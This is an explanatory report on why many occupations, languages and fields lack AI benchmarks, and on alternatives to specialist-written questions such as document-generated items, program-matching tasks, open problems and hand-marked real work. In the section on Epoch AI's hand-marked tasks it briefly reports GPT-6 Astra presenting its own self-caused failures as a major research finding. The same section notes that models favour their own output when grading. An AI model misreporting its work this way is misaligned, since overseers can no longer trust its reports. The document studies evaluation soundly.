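CAISI's budget is small enough to explain much of its difficulty in finding specialists. It received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, as it did in each of the previous two. Mercor pays its contractors that much every two and a half days. Transformer puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, including part of a loan from another government fund. A bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

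The centre's own recruitment page also suggests that money or jobs limited it more than the supply of specialists did. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, showed that none of the six teams was hiring, including the chemistry and biology team and the cyber team, so even a biosecurity expert willing to take a pay cut had no job to apply for. The government's $3 million contract with SecureBio suggests the same, since the government placed a single order for $331,800 and could have asked for much more work.

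More money wouldn't remove every obstacle. Employees have to be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, which rules out many university scientists. The leadership also keeps changing. According to Transformer, the White House removed one head, Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A specialist with a secure university post might reasonably wait to see who is in charge before accepting a tour of duty.

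## Which fields and kinds of work are thinly tested, and is writer supply the cause?

Governments can name the dangerous subjects they want tests for, but for ordinary work and scholarship, someone first has to review the existing benchmarks to find what they leave out.

### A map of tested work

The expert-data company Mercor has mapped which tasks in the US economy AI benchmarks cover. It used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work, which lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Lawyers, for example, have 22 tasks, including drafting contracts and supervising legal assistants. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each prompt to the O\*NET tasks it resembled. A task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it.

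By that standard, benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%. These belong to 208 occupations, and six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. A covered occupation has only four or five covered tasks on average, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks in total.

Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It took its figures for the time spent on each task from Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*. They multiply how often workers do a task, which O\*NET surveys record, by how long it takes each time, which nobody records. To estimate these durations, they have a language model pick which of two tasks takes longer, then look for durations that fit those comparisons and add up to a normal working day.

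Suppose an office worker answers 20 calls and writes one report in eight hours, and the model rates the report as taking longer than a call. The calls could then take five minutes each and fill 21% of the day, or 15 minutes each and fill 63%. Real occupations have more tasks, and the additional comparisons narrow the range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also collected data from workers in several occupations, but the 90% figure still depends on estimates from such comparisons.

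It also includes hours spent laying bricks or bathing patients, which no test of a chatbot could measure. The testing gap is therefore smaller for work that today's models could attempt.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Mercor wanted tests in which a model does a job rather than answers questions about it, that resemble real work, and that have at least 25 public tasks. It exempted its own benchmarks, whose private prompts it can read, from the last rule. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, because software engineering and research would otherwise have dominated. That limit makes computing look less thoroughly tested than it is.

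Mercor also left out saturated benchmarks, so work that models already do well can look untested. The map includes only 29 benchmarks, so it must miss some coverage, which is why Mercor calls the results provisional.

Mercor has an interest in finding gaps because it sells "human expertise", which it calls the bottleneck in AI. Its chief executive, Foody, expects every job to need its own AI agents and wants to supply the data and tests for them. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but someone without a product to sell should repeat them with a longer list.

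### A different count

Mercor borrowed its matching method from an academic paper, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task step by step, for instance in a web browser. The benchmarks have 72,342 tasks, and the researchers used a model to match a sample of 10,288 to job families and skills. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

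Wang and colleagues didn't cap any field. They measured each field's share of the examples, so their figures look quite different from Mercor's:

| Field | Occupations covered (Mercor) | Share of examples (Wang and colleagues) | Share of the work that is digital (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5 of 7 | 0.3% | 70% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 19 of 56 | 0.7% | 71% |

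Law looks well covered in one column and almost absent in the next, and both can be true. Wang and colleagues' 0.3% is about 58 examples, which could give several legal tasks five prompts each. Mercor's list also includes its own benchmarks, one of which tests the work of associates at large law firms. So law can count as covered with a few dozen prompts, most of them about one kind of lawyer.

Computing dominates the uncapped count. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) cite Wang and colleagues' finding that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding. They put the related occupations at 3.5% of US jobs, while Wang and colleagues put computer and mathematical work at 7.6% of employment, but both figures are far below 39.7%.

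A test with more questions doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of work. The WorkArena benchmark has 16,833 office software tasks. By Wang and colleagues' percentages, these cover six of 23 job families and nine of 41 skills. The 220 public tasks in OpenAI's *GDPval* cover 11 job families and 24 skills.

The matching rule also affects the result. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) sorted 452 public benchmarks into the same 41 O\*NET activities by what each one mainly measures, and found none for physical or managerial activities. Wang and colleagues counted each example towards every skill it involves, and found at least one example for 35 of the 41. A task that asks an agent to email a colleague may count as coordinating with others, but it's a weak test of whether the agent could run a team.

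### Thirteen questions on history

Academic benchmarks lean towards science and engineering. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and science, engineering and medicine account for 77% of SuperGPQA. KINA, which Jin and colleagues designed to represent 261 subfields fairly, has about 308 engineering questions out of 899, compared with 19 in sociology, 13 in history and 13 in philosophy.

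Jin and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the number of subfields in each discipline. They started from the official US classification of degree programmes, which divides engineering into many subfields. KINA averages 3.4 questions per subfield, so its 13 history questions are about as many as four subfields would get. Hiring more historians wouldn't have changed that unless the organisers had also changed the quotas. The organisers paid more in niche disciplines, but it is unknown whether this changed the mix of subjects.

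With so few questions, the scores are hard to interpret. The ten best models range from 24% to 62% in sociology, and Jin and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that the best models differ more in the humanities and social sciences than in the sciences. But if ten equally good models made unrelated mistakes on 19 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure is 11.2. In engineering, chance alone would give 2.8 points, and the actual figure is 4.7. The engineering scores therefore probably reflect real differences between models, while the differences in sociology may be due entirely to chance.

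### Languages and local knowledge

Many tests exist in languages other than English, but for most languages they cover few kinds of task. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 with the fewest typically have tests for one to three, mostly translation and sorting texts by sentiment or topic. South America and Oceania have hardly any coverage.

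Uppadhyay and colleagues say that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but their count, 48 of 219, is 22%. Whichever figure is right, nobody can check a model's result in those languages against a second test.

Many of the tests are also translations. Of the combinations of dataset and language, 56% were translated from English and only 36% were original. A question about an American tax return, translated into Hindi, tests whether a model can read Hindi but not whether it knows Indian tax law. KINA has a similar bias, because Jin and colleagues accept mainly English-language journals, a Chinese journal index and other established sources as proof of an answer. They acknowledge that this may leave out subjects whose standard works differ by region, such as comparative law.

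A shortage of writers doesn't explain this pattern well. Europe and East Asia depend on translation the most, though native specialists should be easiest to find there. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original tests because some projects wrote them from scratch. Cost is a better explanation, since one set of questions can be translated cheaply into dozens of languages.

Medicine gives similar evidence. Of the 56 medical benchmarks in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), 45 use English and 17 use Chinese, while languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese appear in two to six each. Many doctors work in those languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) left out English benchmarks when collecting its sample, yet English was still the most common language, appearing nearly 1,000 times. When the organisers of Global PIQA asked for everyday questions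 in neglected languages, contributors in more than 65 countries responded.

### Manual skill and unwritten rules

Only two of the 43 benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' sample are about physical work, and they contain 490 of the 72,342 tasks, or 0.7%. The obvious reason is that a language model can't do physical work such as soldering a pipe, and having more plumbers to write questions wouldn't change that.

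A test can still cover what a plumber ought to know. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions on 116 occupations, drawn from official and professional documents. Leading models of early 2026 scored about 78 to 80% on the work of healthcare practitioners, 44 to 46% on installation, maintenance and repair, and 36 to 43% on office and administrative support. GPT-5.4 got every question about sheet metal workers and game wardens wrong, but there are only about four questions per occupation, so this is weak evidence about either job. The gap between the broader groups is more informative, although nobody matched the difficulty of the questions across fields.

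Some knowledge isn't written down anywhere. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge within organisations, gives examples like the reasons behind a design decision, memories of past failures, and a team's private conventions. Employees are often too busy to explain these things or don't know who would benefit. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that confidently submitted well-formed code that failed every test, because the code broke a convention that appeared nowhere in the instructions or the code the agent could read.

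Recruiting more writers helps only if they can put what they know into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reviews research on expertise which suggests that experts often can't. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse without being able to name the signs. To test this kind of knowledge, a test builder would probably have to record experts at work and turn their decisions into questions.

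### Five explanations

Lawyers and legal secretaries make a useful comparison. They work in the same offices on the same cases, and Mercor rates their work as similarly exposed to AI. Yet its 29 benchmarks cover lawyers' exposed tasks heavily and those of legal secretaries and court clerks hardly at all. The five most plausible explanations for gaps in coverage make different predictions about this pair:

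| Explanation | Work that should have few tests | Who should be better covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Few writers | Work whose specialists are rare or expensive | Legal secretaries |
| Low commercial demand | Work on which employers spend little | Lawyers |
| Difficult automatic marking | Work without short, checkable answers | Legal secretaries |
| Confidential data | Work with private records | Neither |
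| Benchmark authors' interests | Work far from computing and research | Neither, or perhaps lawyers |

A benchmark needs a few dozen people from an occupation, and either lawyers or legal secretaries could supply that many. A legal secretary's time also costs less than a lawyer's. If the difficulty of hiring specialists determined coverage, legal secretaries would have at least as many tests as lawyers.

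**Low commercial demand.** An AI developer has more to gain from a product that drafts contracts than from one that books courtrooms, so it will pay more to find out whether its model can draft them. Across fields, tests are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a larger wage bill (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay). A hypothetical occupation of 700,000 people earning an average of $150,000 has a wage bill of $105 billion, while one of 150,000 people earning an average of $50,000 has a wage bill of $7.5 billion. This pattern fits Mercor's observation that smaller, middle-income office jobs are left out.

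But Mercor chose benchmarks partly for their economic value, which alone would produce some of this pattern. Saturation could also explain some of it. Wan and colleagues found that models differed little on tasks such as keeping medical records or tracking equipment, so a test of a secretary's filing may not be much use for comparing models. However, the low office-support scores in Krishnan and colleagues' results suggest that models still make many mistakes such a test could detect, at least about rules and procedures.

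Demand also doesn't explain why management is thinly tested. Wang and colleagues call it one of the most valuable fields and found that 88% of it is digital, yet it accounts for only 1.4% of their examples. Community service is a smaller puzzle. In Mercor's map, benchmarks cover ten of the family's 14 occupations, even though such work is seldom well paid. But one prompt can count towards several similar occupations, so a handful of prompts about writing case reports might account for much of that coverage.

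**The difficulty of automatic marking** could explain why management is thinly tested, since no program can check whether a reorganisation was wise. Wang and colleagues think test builders have followed "methodological convenience", favouring fields where they can state a task clearly and verify the result easily.

Marking by hand takes a lot of expert time. For *GDPval*, experts compared each model's work with a human professional's nine times on each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour. If they made the comparisons one at a time, every new model would take about 2,000 hours to mark. OpenAI's automated marker agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't consider the marker a full substitute for experts.

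However, difficulty in marking can't explain why legal secretaries' work is thinly tested, because a program can check a hearing date or a form much more easily than it can judge the quality of a legal brief.

**Confidential data.** A law firm's files are equally private whoever handles them, so confidentiality doesn't explain the difference between these two occupations. It probably matters more in hospitals and banks. Wan and colleagues found that, apart from the chatbots' own limits, privacy and proprietary systems were the main obstacles to AI saving workers more time. The same obstacles would make it just as hard to turn the work into a public test.

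Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, lists five obstacles a bank faces in testing models on its own data. Only one, writing examples that separate the best models, depends mainly on expertise. The others are the pace of new releases, the cost of running tests, the security checks each model must pass first, and the need to update questions when products and regulations change.

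Confidentiality may also be one reason Mercor's map shows only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations as covered. The map overstates this gap, because it leaves out tests that consist only of questions, and medicine has dozens of those.

Some fields may be thinly tested because AI researchers write many benchmarks themselves and naturally test the work they understand. Programming is the clearest example, but it is also lucrative and easy to mark, which could explain its heavy coverage too. Multilingual benchmarks are better evidence. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that researchers had created most of the datasets, while community volunteers and crowd workers had created few. A researcher might also think of testing a lawyer's work before a court clerk's because the profession is better known.

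The examples of lawyers and secretaries suggest that demand, rather than a shortage of writers, explains which fields are thinly tested, though the authors' interests may also be a cause. Management shows that a profitable field can still have few tests if the work is hard to mark.

### The payer chooses the occupations

*GDPval* is the clearest case of economic value determining which work is tested, because OpenAI published its selection rule. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of their work was digital. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year.

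OpenAI then recruited writers with at least four years in the occupation, and they averaged 14. It obtained at least 30 tasks for every occupation, 1,320 in all. A task took a professional seven hours on average, and each went through at least three human reviews. The writers' former employers include Goldman Sachs, but also Budget Rent a Car and Kmart. A serious shortage of writers in some of these occupations would probably have left them with fewer tasks or kept them out altogether, and there is no sign of either.

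OpenAI also chose to leave manual work out of the first version. It excluded tasks that involve personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and those that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge.

Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, or at least $11,000 per occupation. At that rate, 30 tasks for each of the other 879 occupations on Mercor's map, many of which are mostly physical, would cost about $10 million. The true cost would be higher, but the largest AI developers could easily afford it, so cost alone can't explain why so few office jobs have tests.

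Companies that already have the specialists make similar choices. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* lists the four jobs in its first benchmark as investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm and primary care doctor. A later benchmark covers accounting. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests tax work, with 50 simulated cases and 1,789 files. Their customers want bankers, even though these companies could presumably find office administrators at least as easily.

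Paying for coverage once isn't enough, because models improve until they score well on the existing tests. On Mercor's leaderboard, several models score about 85% on GDPval's public tasks but only about 58 to 63% on Mercor's extended version, which it keeps private. As public tests saturate, only fields where somebody pays for replacements will keep useful ones.

### Where specialists are scarce

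A shortage of people is a better explanation when a question needs knowledge that few people have, whatever the pay. Fault diagnosis in industrial equipment may be one such field. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) gave 40 questions to practitioners who said they had experience with the machines involved. They scored 43.8% on air-handling units and 41.7% on chillers, and the best practitioner got 27 of the 40 right. If the questions are sound, a test builder can't assume that someone who maintains chillers will write a correct answer key.

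The low scores may have another cause. The benchmark's questions come from formal monitoring rules, so a good mechanic may find faults by a different method and still miss the expected answer. Asking the mechanics to diagnose real machines would show which explanation is right.

Shortages are also likely where a writer needs two uncommon qualifications. Suppose a language has 200,000 speakers and one in 500 is a doctor, which makes 400 doctors. If one in 20 of them has the time and interest to write test questions, there are 20 possible writers for all of medicine. Perhaps one is a cardiologist, and she would have nobody to review her questions. A lack of people can therefore explain why small languages lack medical tests, but not why they lack common-sense tests, since thousands of speakers could write everyday questions.

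Secret government tests have the same problem, because the writer needs both expertise in weapons and a security clearance. Qualified writers are even scarcer for tests of a single workplace's unwritten rules. Perhaps five people know why a company's billing system rounds down on Fridays, and recruiting can't find more. Hardly anyone outside the company would pay for such a test, so the shortage of writers coincides with low demand.

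### Records that would separate the causes

As with Humanity's Last Exam, the accepted questions alone don't reveal the reason for a gap. Here are invented recruitment records for four fields, all of which end up with ten questions or fewer:

| Stage | Legal secretaries | Chiller mechanics | Hospital pharmacists | Historians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified and willing | 0 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
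| Drafts submitted | 0 | 18 | 12 | 180 |
| Questions accepted | 0 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Of the four groups, only the mechanics are scarce. Nobody asked the secretaries to write questions. The pharmacists were willing but wrote few, perhaps because their hospitals wouldn't let them use real cases. The historians wrote many, but the project rejected 95% of them. To interpret that rejection rate, the test's builder would also have to record why each draft failed, since a ban on open-ended answers needs a different remedy from careless writing.

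Few builders publish anything like this. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found pay disclosed for 17 and workers' backgrounds described for eight. Without pay figures, an outsider can't tell whether 294 mechanics were unqualified or just unwilling to work for $20 an hour.

A zero in the secretaries' column could reflect either what customers want or what benchmark authors find interesting. Comparing benchmarks by who paid for them would help separate these causes. If company-funded tests concentrate on the occupations with the largest total wages and university-funded tests on the researchers' own fields, both causes are at work. In that case, a grant reserved for court clerks and legal secretaries would fill a gap that neither group has much reason to fill.

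## Can AI models or ready-made tasks replace specialist writers?

An AI model could draft a test for court clerks from a court's rulebook, without any clerk having to think of a question. Test builders have also borrowed tasks from existing software, used problems that nobody has solved, and had professionals mark AI models' attempts at tasks from the professionals' everyday work. All of these methods save specialists some writing, but most create other work that only specialists can do.

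### Questions written from documents

Writing a question with the relevant page at hand is much easier for a model than answering that question without the page. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, built a system that uses this difference. It splits a document into sections and has a language model list topics in each that would make difficult questions. The model then writes one question per topic, along with the answer and a justification. For example, one model used a paragraph on a war between Britain and France to write a question about the year in which French ships had successfully defended the fortress of Louisbourg, with the years 1755 to 1758 as options.

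To test whether such questions could replace human ones, Majurski and Matuszek took up to 100 passages from each of 12 older datasets that already came with questions, and compared models' scores on the old questions and the new ones. The two sets ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, so scores on one set account for only about 55% of the variation in the other.

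This is good evidence that a model can replace the people who wrote reading questions for datasets like SQuAD, most of whom were not specialists trying to defeat a leading model. However, a language model had also reworded most of the old questions to make sense without the passage and supplied their wrong options, so the comparison wasn't purely between human and machine writing. The tested models also varied in size, and almost any sensible test will rank a small model below a much larger one. The builder of a hard test wants to separate the best few models.

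People checked the answer keys less than a hard benchmark's questions would require. Another model, given the source passage, rated each answer from 1 to 10, and answers from the more capable question-writing models averaged above 9.5. An average that high could still include some very poor answers. If 5% scored 1 and the rest scored 10, the average would be 9.55.

Scientific papers offer harder material than encyclopedia passages. For *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) started with 22 recent *Nature* and *Cell* papers on single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Models extracted ten findings from each paper, matched each finding with the scientists' published code, and assembled that code into an analysis meant to reproduce it. Human reviewers then ran the code, fixed small problems such as mismatched column names, and compared the output with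 the paper's figures and statistics.

Only 41 of the 220 findings passed, and they came from 13 of the papers. Many of the others may well be true. In several cases, the model had invented the output of a specialised tool or used the tool wrongly, so the reviewers couldn't confirm the result. Panigrahi and colleagues turned some of these cases into 12 extra questions for AI agents with access to such tools.

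For each finding that passed, a model drafted two open-ended questions and two multiple-choice ones, making about 82 of each kind in total. An automatic filter removed questions that models could answer from memory. People then removed duplicates, invented details and anything based on a part of the finding that the code hadn't confirmed, which left 50 of each kind.

The reviewers needed to know how to run and interpret a biological analysis, but they didn't have to make a discovery, because the papers already contained one. Journals and research funders had already paid for most of the specialist labour. A field with few published datasets has much less of this labour to reuse.

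### Thirty-one cents a question

The lowest published price is $0.31 in model fees for each accepted question, reported in *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026). FinInteract tests whether a model detects that a question about a company's accounts has more than one defensible answer. For instance, Meta's operating income for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its apps division, because another division lost money. The model can ask a simulated user which figure they want.

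GPT-5 wrote the questions from company filings in English and Chinese, and software rejected malformed drafts. OpenAI models then made ten attempts at each remaining question without being told the intended meaning. A question was discarded if the models guessed both the meaning and the answer in two or more attempts.

The 31 cents per question covers model fees but not human review. Two annotators with professional finance qualifications reviewed questions for real ambiguity and correct answers. If each earned $100 an hour and spent ten minutes on every question, they would add about $33 per question, more than a hundred times the model fees. Checking only a sample would cost less but leave more mistakes. The fee estimate is also rough because it comes from instrumented runs with 26 passages.

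These questions are harder than the payments questions in *BENCHCOMPASS*, which the best models mostly got right. No model got more than 44% right when it had to find out the intended meaning for itself, but the five models tested with the meaning supplied scored 90 to 95%. So a model can write questions that stump other models, at least when it withholds information from them. But two human annotators who could ask one yes-or-no question scored only 30% on a sample of 50, so part of the difficulty must be guessing the intended reading, which was chosen by GPT-5 rather than a real analyst.

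Each question cost only $0.31 in fees, so money didn't limit the number of questions. Only 11.3% of the candidate passages produced an acceptable question, and most of the rest contained no usable ambiguity. Wang and colleagues conclude that the constraint is the supply of suitable passages, and that choosing passages better would help more than running more models.

That constraint also determined the mix of subjects. Of the 173 questions, 157 were about which part of a company or which measure of profit the user meant. Seven were about the time period, and none were about whether a filing had later been amended. The other nine were about the rules for when a company counts its revenue. The researchers audited those nine, found most of them unconvincing, and recommend rebuilding the category with analysts. Models produced many questions about ambiguities that are obvious from the filings,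 but specialists still had to supply the subtle ones.

Documents therefore help most in fields that have few tests but are well documented, which may include much of a court clerk's work. They help least with a workplace's unwritten rules, because there is no text for a model to work from.

### Programs that supply their own answers

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with the AI evaluation organisation METR, takes its answers from existing software. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input.

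A simple example is `dirname`, which gives the folder part of a file's location. For "/home/anna/report.txt", it returns "/home/anna". The rebuilt program has to give the same output as the original for that input and any other the test tries. The original program can supply the correct answer for any input, and nobody can dispute those answers, because the task is to match what the original does, including its quirks.

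Difficulty grows with the size of the program. The simplest programs have ten to a hundred lines, while the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, has tens of millions. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, liked the idea of raising the difficulty almost without limit within one set-up. An ordinary question bank can't do that, because a writer has to think of each harder question separately.

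Models caught up faster than he expected, and they had saturated many of his early tasks before release. When he described the project earlier in 2026, the hardest program that models could definitely rebuild was a text converter with about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, but called this extremely speculative. The best models made substantial progress on the largest programs he had prepared, which had about 100,000 lines, but didn't finish them even after processing up to a billion tokens (word fragments). His best guess was that they would finish if they could process more.

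Larger programs are available, but someone has to prepare them. Adamczewski, the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, thought three experienced engineers would have sped the project up a lot. MirrorCode therefore replaces question writers with software engineers, who are much easier to find than specialists in modular representation theory.

Few other fields have anything like that working copy. It has to give the right result for any input, immediately and at almost no cost, and matching it has to be the whole aim of the task. A chemist can't run a reaction thousands of times that quickly or cheaply. A judge won't decide the same case again with one fact changed, and two excellent legal briefs on the same case may look nothing alike.

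Games come close to replacing specialist writers, because the game's own rules determine whether a player has won. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark uses the card game Slay the Spire, which has built-in difficulty settings. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic setting. At the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. A benchmark builder could keep using the hardest setting for a while without writing new tasks.

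Tests that rely on these automatic checks cover narrow subjects. Adamczewski presents MirrorCode as a test of *precisely specified* software tasks, while much software work starts with a vague request from someone who doesn't yet know what they want. SpireClimb tests whether a model can make a long series of decisions and click on the right things on a screen, which may also matter for office work. Neither test fills the gaps in management or law, and programming already had more tests than almost any other field.

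### Problems that nobody has solved

A test also doesn't need an answer key if a correct answer is easy to check. Until 2019, for example, nobody knew three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. Finding them took an enormous search, but a program can check any three numbers in a fraction of a second.

In Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, the mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program that checks proposed solutions. Since nobody knows the solution in advance, a model can't have memorised it, and the writer can't have entered a wrong one. The program may still contain a mistake or accept something the mathematician didn't intend, so another specialist has to review it too.

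The arrangement saves the work of solving a problem, but someone still has to find one. Ideas for suitable problems remain Burnham's main bottleneck, and he admits that the requirements are somewhat unnatural. But a success needs little interpretation, because a mathematician wanted the answer and now has it. After a high score on an exam, people still argue about what the model could do elsewhere.

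Failure is harder to interpret, because a problem that no model solves may be just beyond current models or centuries from a solution, and some problems require finding an object that may not exist. A test builder can't grade the difficulty of unsolved problems as reliably as that of exam questions. Each problem also loses much of its value once somebody publishes the solution, because later models can learn it. A set of 50 problems would last five years if models solved ten a year, but only 15 months if they solved 40 a year.

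The pace of progress in 2026 suggests that builders should plan for the shorter period. Early in the year, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of the original FrontierMath questions, which have known answers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 98% for the model of that name and said it had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

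A 98% score leaves human writers of closed-ended mathematics questions very little to do. If models failed only 2% of drafts, the question that cost $8,000 in the invented example would cost $75,500, and most of the drafts the models failed would probably have wrong answer keys. In practice, a draft at this level would also take far longer than three hours to write. Doubling the number of mathematicians who write such questions would barely help anyone compare the best models. Their time would be better spent finding open problems worth solving.

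More of these problems may soon be available, because models can now write proofs that a computer can check. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports on an AI-made proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe forces between subatomic particles. The proof has a version in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. Humanity's Last Exam had to ban problems that ask for a proof, but a benchmark that uses Lean can include them alongside problems that ask for a number or an example.

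A specialist still has to translate the problem into Lean. If the translation leaves out a condition, a model can prove an easier statement and Lean will accept the proof. In the Yang–Mills case, OpenAI appointed physicists to check the Lean version, and they confirmed it.

### Marking everyday work by hand

If a test uses work that people were going to do anyway, nobody has to invent questions for it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an experiment from February 2026 in which Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents some of his own regular tasks. The agents failed all of them. His colleagues then extended the idea to other jobs in the organisation.

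In October they gave six models 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would have, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues. A score of 100% would mean the organisation could hand the task over to the model.

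Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 65% each. They stress that this is still a failing mark, since a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. The marks a model misses may also be the hardest to get. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a major finding about the models it was studying.

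An answer key might have missed that mistake, because the report could have had the right format and correctly calculated figures. Catching it took someone who knew how such experiments go wrong. In graphic design, it also took a person to see that Fable 5.1 had produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of the house style.

The results of a new round came out on 17 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor's work on data centres. Marking by hand showed a 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

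That difference comes from a small set of tasks at one research organisation. With 11 tasks, a model that goes from half marks to full marks on one of them raises its average by 4.5 points. The staff also drop tasks that models can do, such as a simple chart that Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt. Counting that chart as a twelfth task with full marks would have raised an average of 65% to about 68%. Dropping such tasks is a mild form of adversarial filtering, although Epoch AI removed this one because it now partly automates the task.

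The Remote Labor Index similarly uses freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and architectural drawings. People compare each AI result with a paid professional's work and decide whether it is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026).

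Tasks taken from real work can still be unrealistic in some ways. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, looked at this index, *GDPval* and a test of corporate professionals' work. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas an employee usually has to work out what the task is and which colleague has a missing file. Epoch AI's tests are closer to this because the models have to gather some of the context themselves.

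### Does the shortage move to the graders?

An answer key costs the same however many models take the test, but the cost of marking by hand grows with each model. Six models doing 11 tasks each produce 66 pieces of work. If each piece took two hours to mark at $100 an hour, marking them all would cost $13,200, less than two of the hypothetical $8,000 questions. Marking the same tasks for a public leaderboard of 200 models would cost $440,000.

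Marking by hand is affordable for a small test. Adamczewski points out that it used to be far too expensive because benchmarks had a thousand or so questions. Now a test may consist of one huge task that costs tens of thousands of dollars to run, and a few days of an expert's time would add relatively little to that cost. The disadvantage is that nobody can get a new model's score on the day the model comes out.

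More people can probably judge work than write questions that stump a model. Judging is already part of many jobs. Burnham's example is a senior insurance claims adjuster who signs off on reports by junior adjusters. She may be unable to invent a hard exam question about insurance, but she decides every day whether a report is good enough.

Some professions already have systems for judging work. Google had its AI model's answers to the International Mathematical Olympiad marked by the contest's own judges, who also marked the students' work. Two judges mark each answer against detailed criteria, which they refine as unexpected solutions come in. Burnham and Adamczewski suggest doing the same with short-story competitions and academic peer review. Academic reviewers are already scarce, and AI companies might have to pay them for the extra work. That could ease the shortage if it brought more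 money into reviewing.

Judging gets harder as the work improves. Many early failures on the Remote Labor Index were obvious. Anyone could have marked the unrecognisable blob that one model produced when it had to draw the Superman logo. Now that the best model succeeds on about one project in six, graders must more often decide between two competent pieces of work. The professionals who marked *GDPval* often disagreed, but they justified each choice in writing, so others can at least examine their reasons.

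Suppose a grader catches 90% of obvious errors but only 30% of subtle ones. A weaker model's report with three obvious errors will get past her once in a thousand times, while a better model's report with one subtle error will get past her 70% of the time, even if that error is serious enough to fail it. The better model's score will then be far too high, and the grader will have no way of knowing. She may also mark down work that is better than her own. For example, a tax adviser could reject a memo for relying on a recent ruling she hasn't heard of.

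AI graders don't solve this problem yet. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a model that graded its own reports would be too generous. HeurekaBench has GPT-4o break an agent's answer into separate facts and compare them with those in the published study. This is a sensible way to mark a long answer, but it requires a published study, and an agent gets no extra credit for discovering something the scientists missed.

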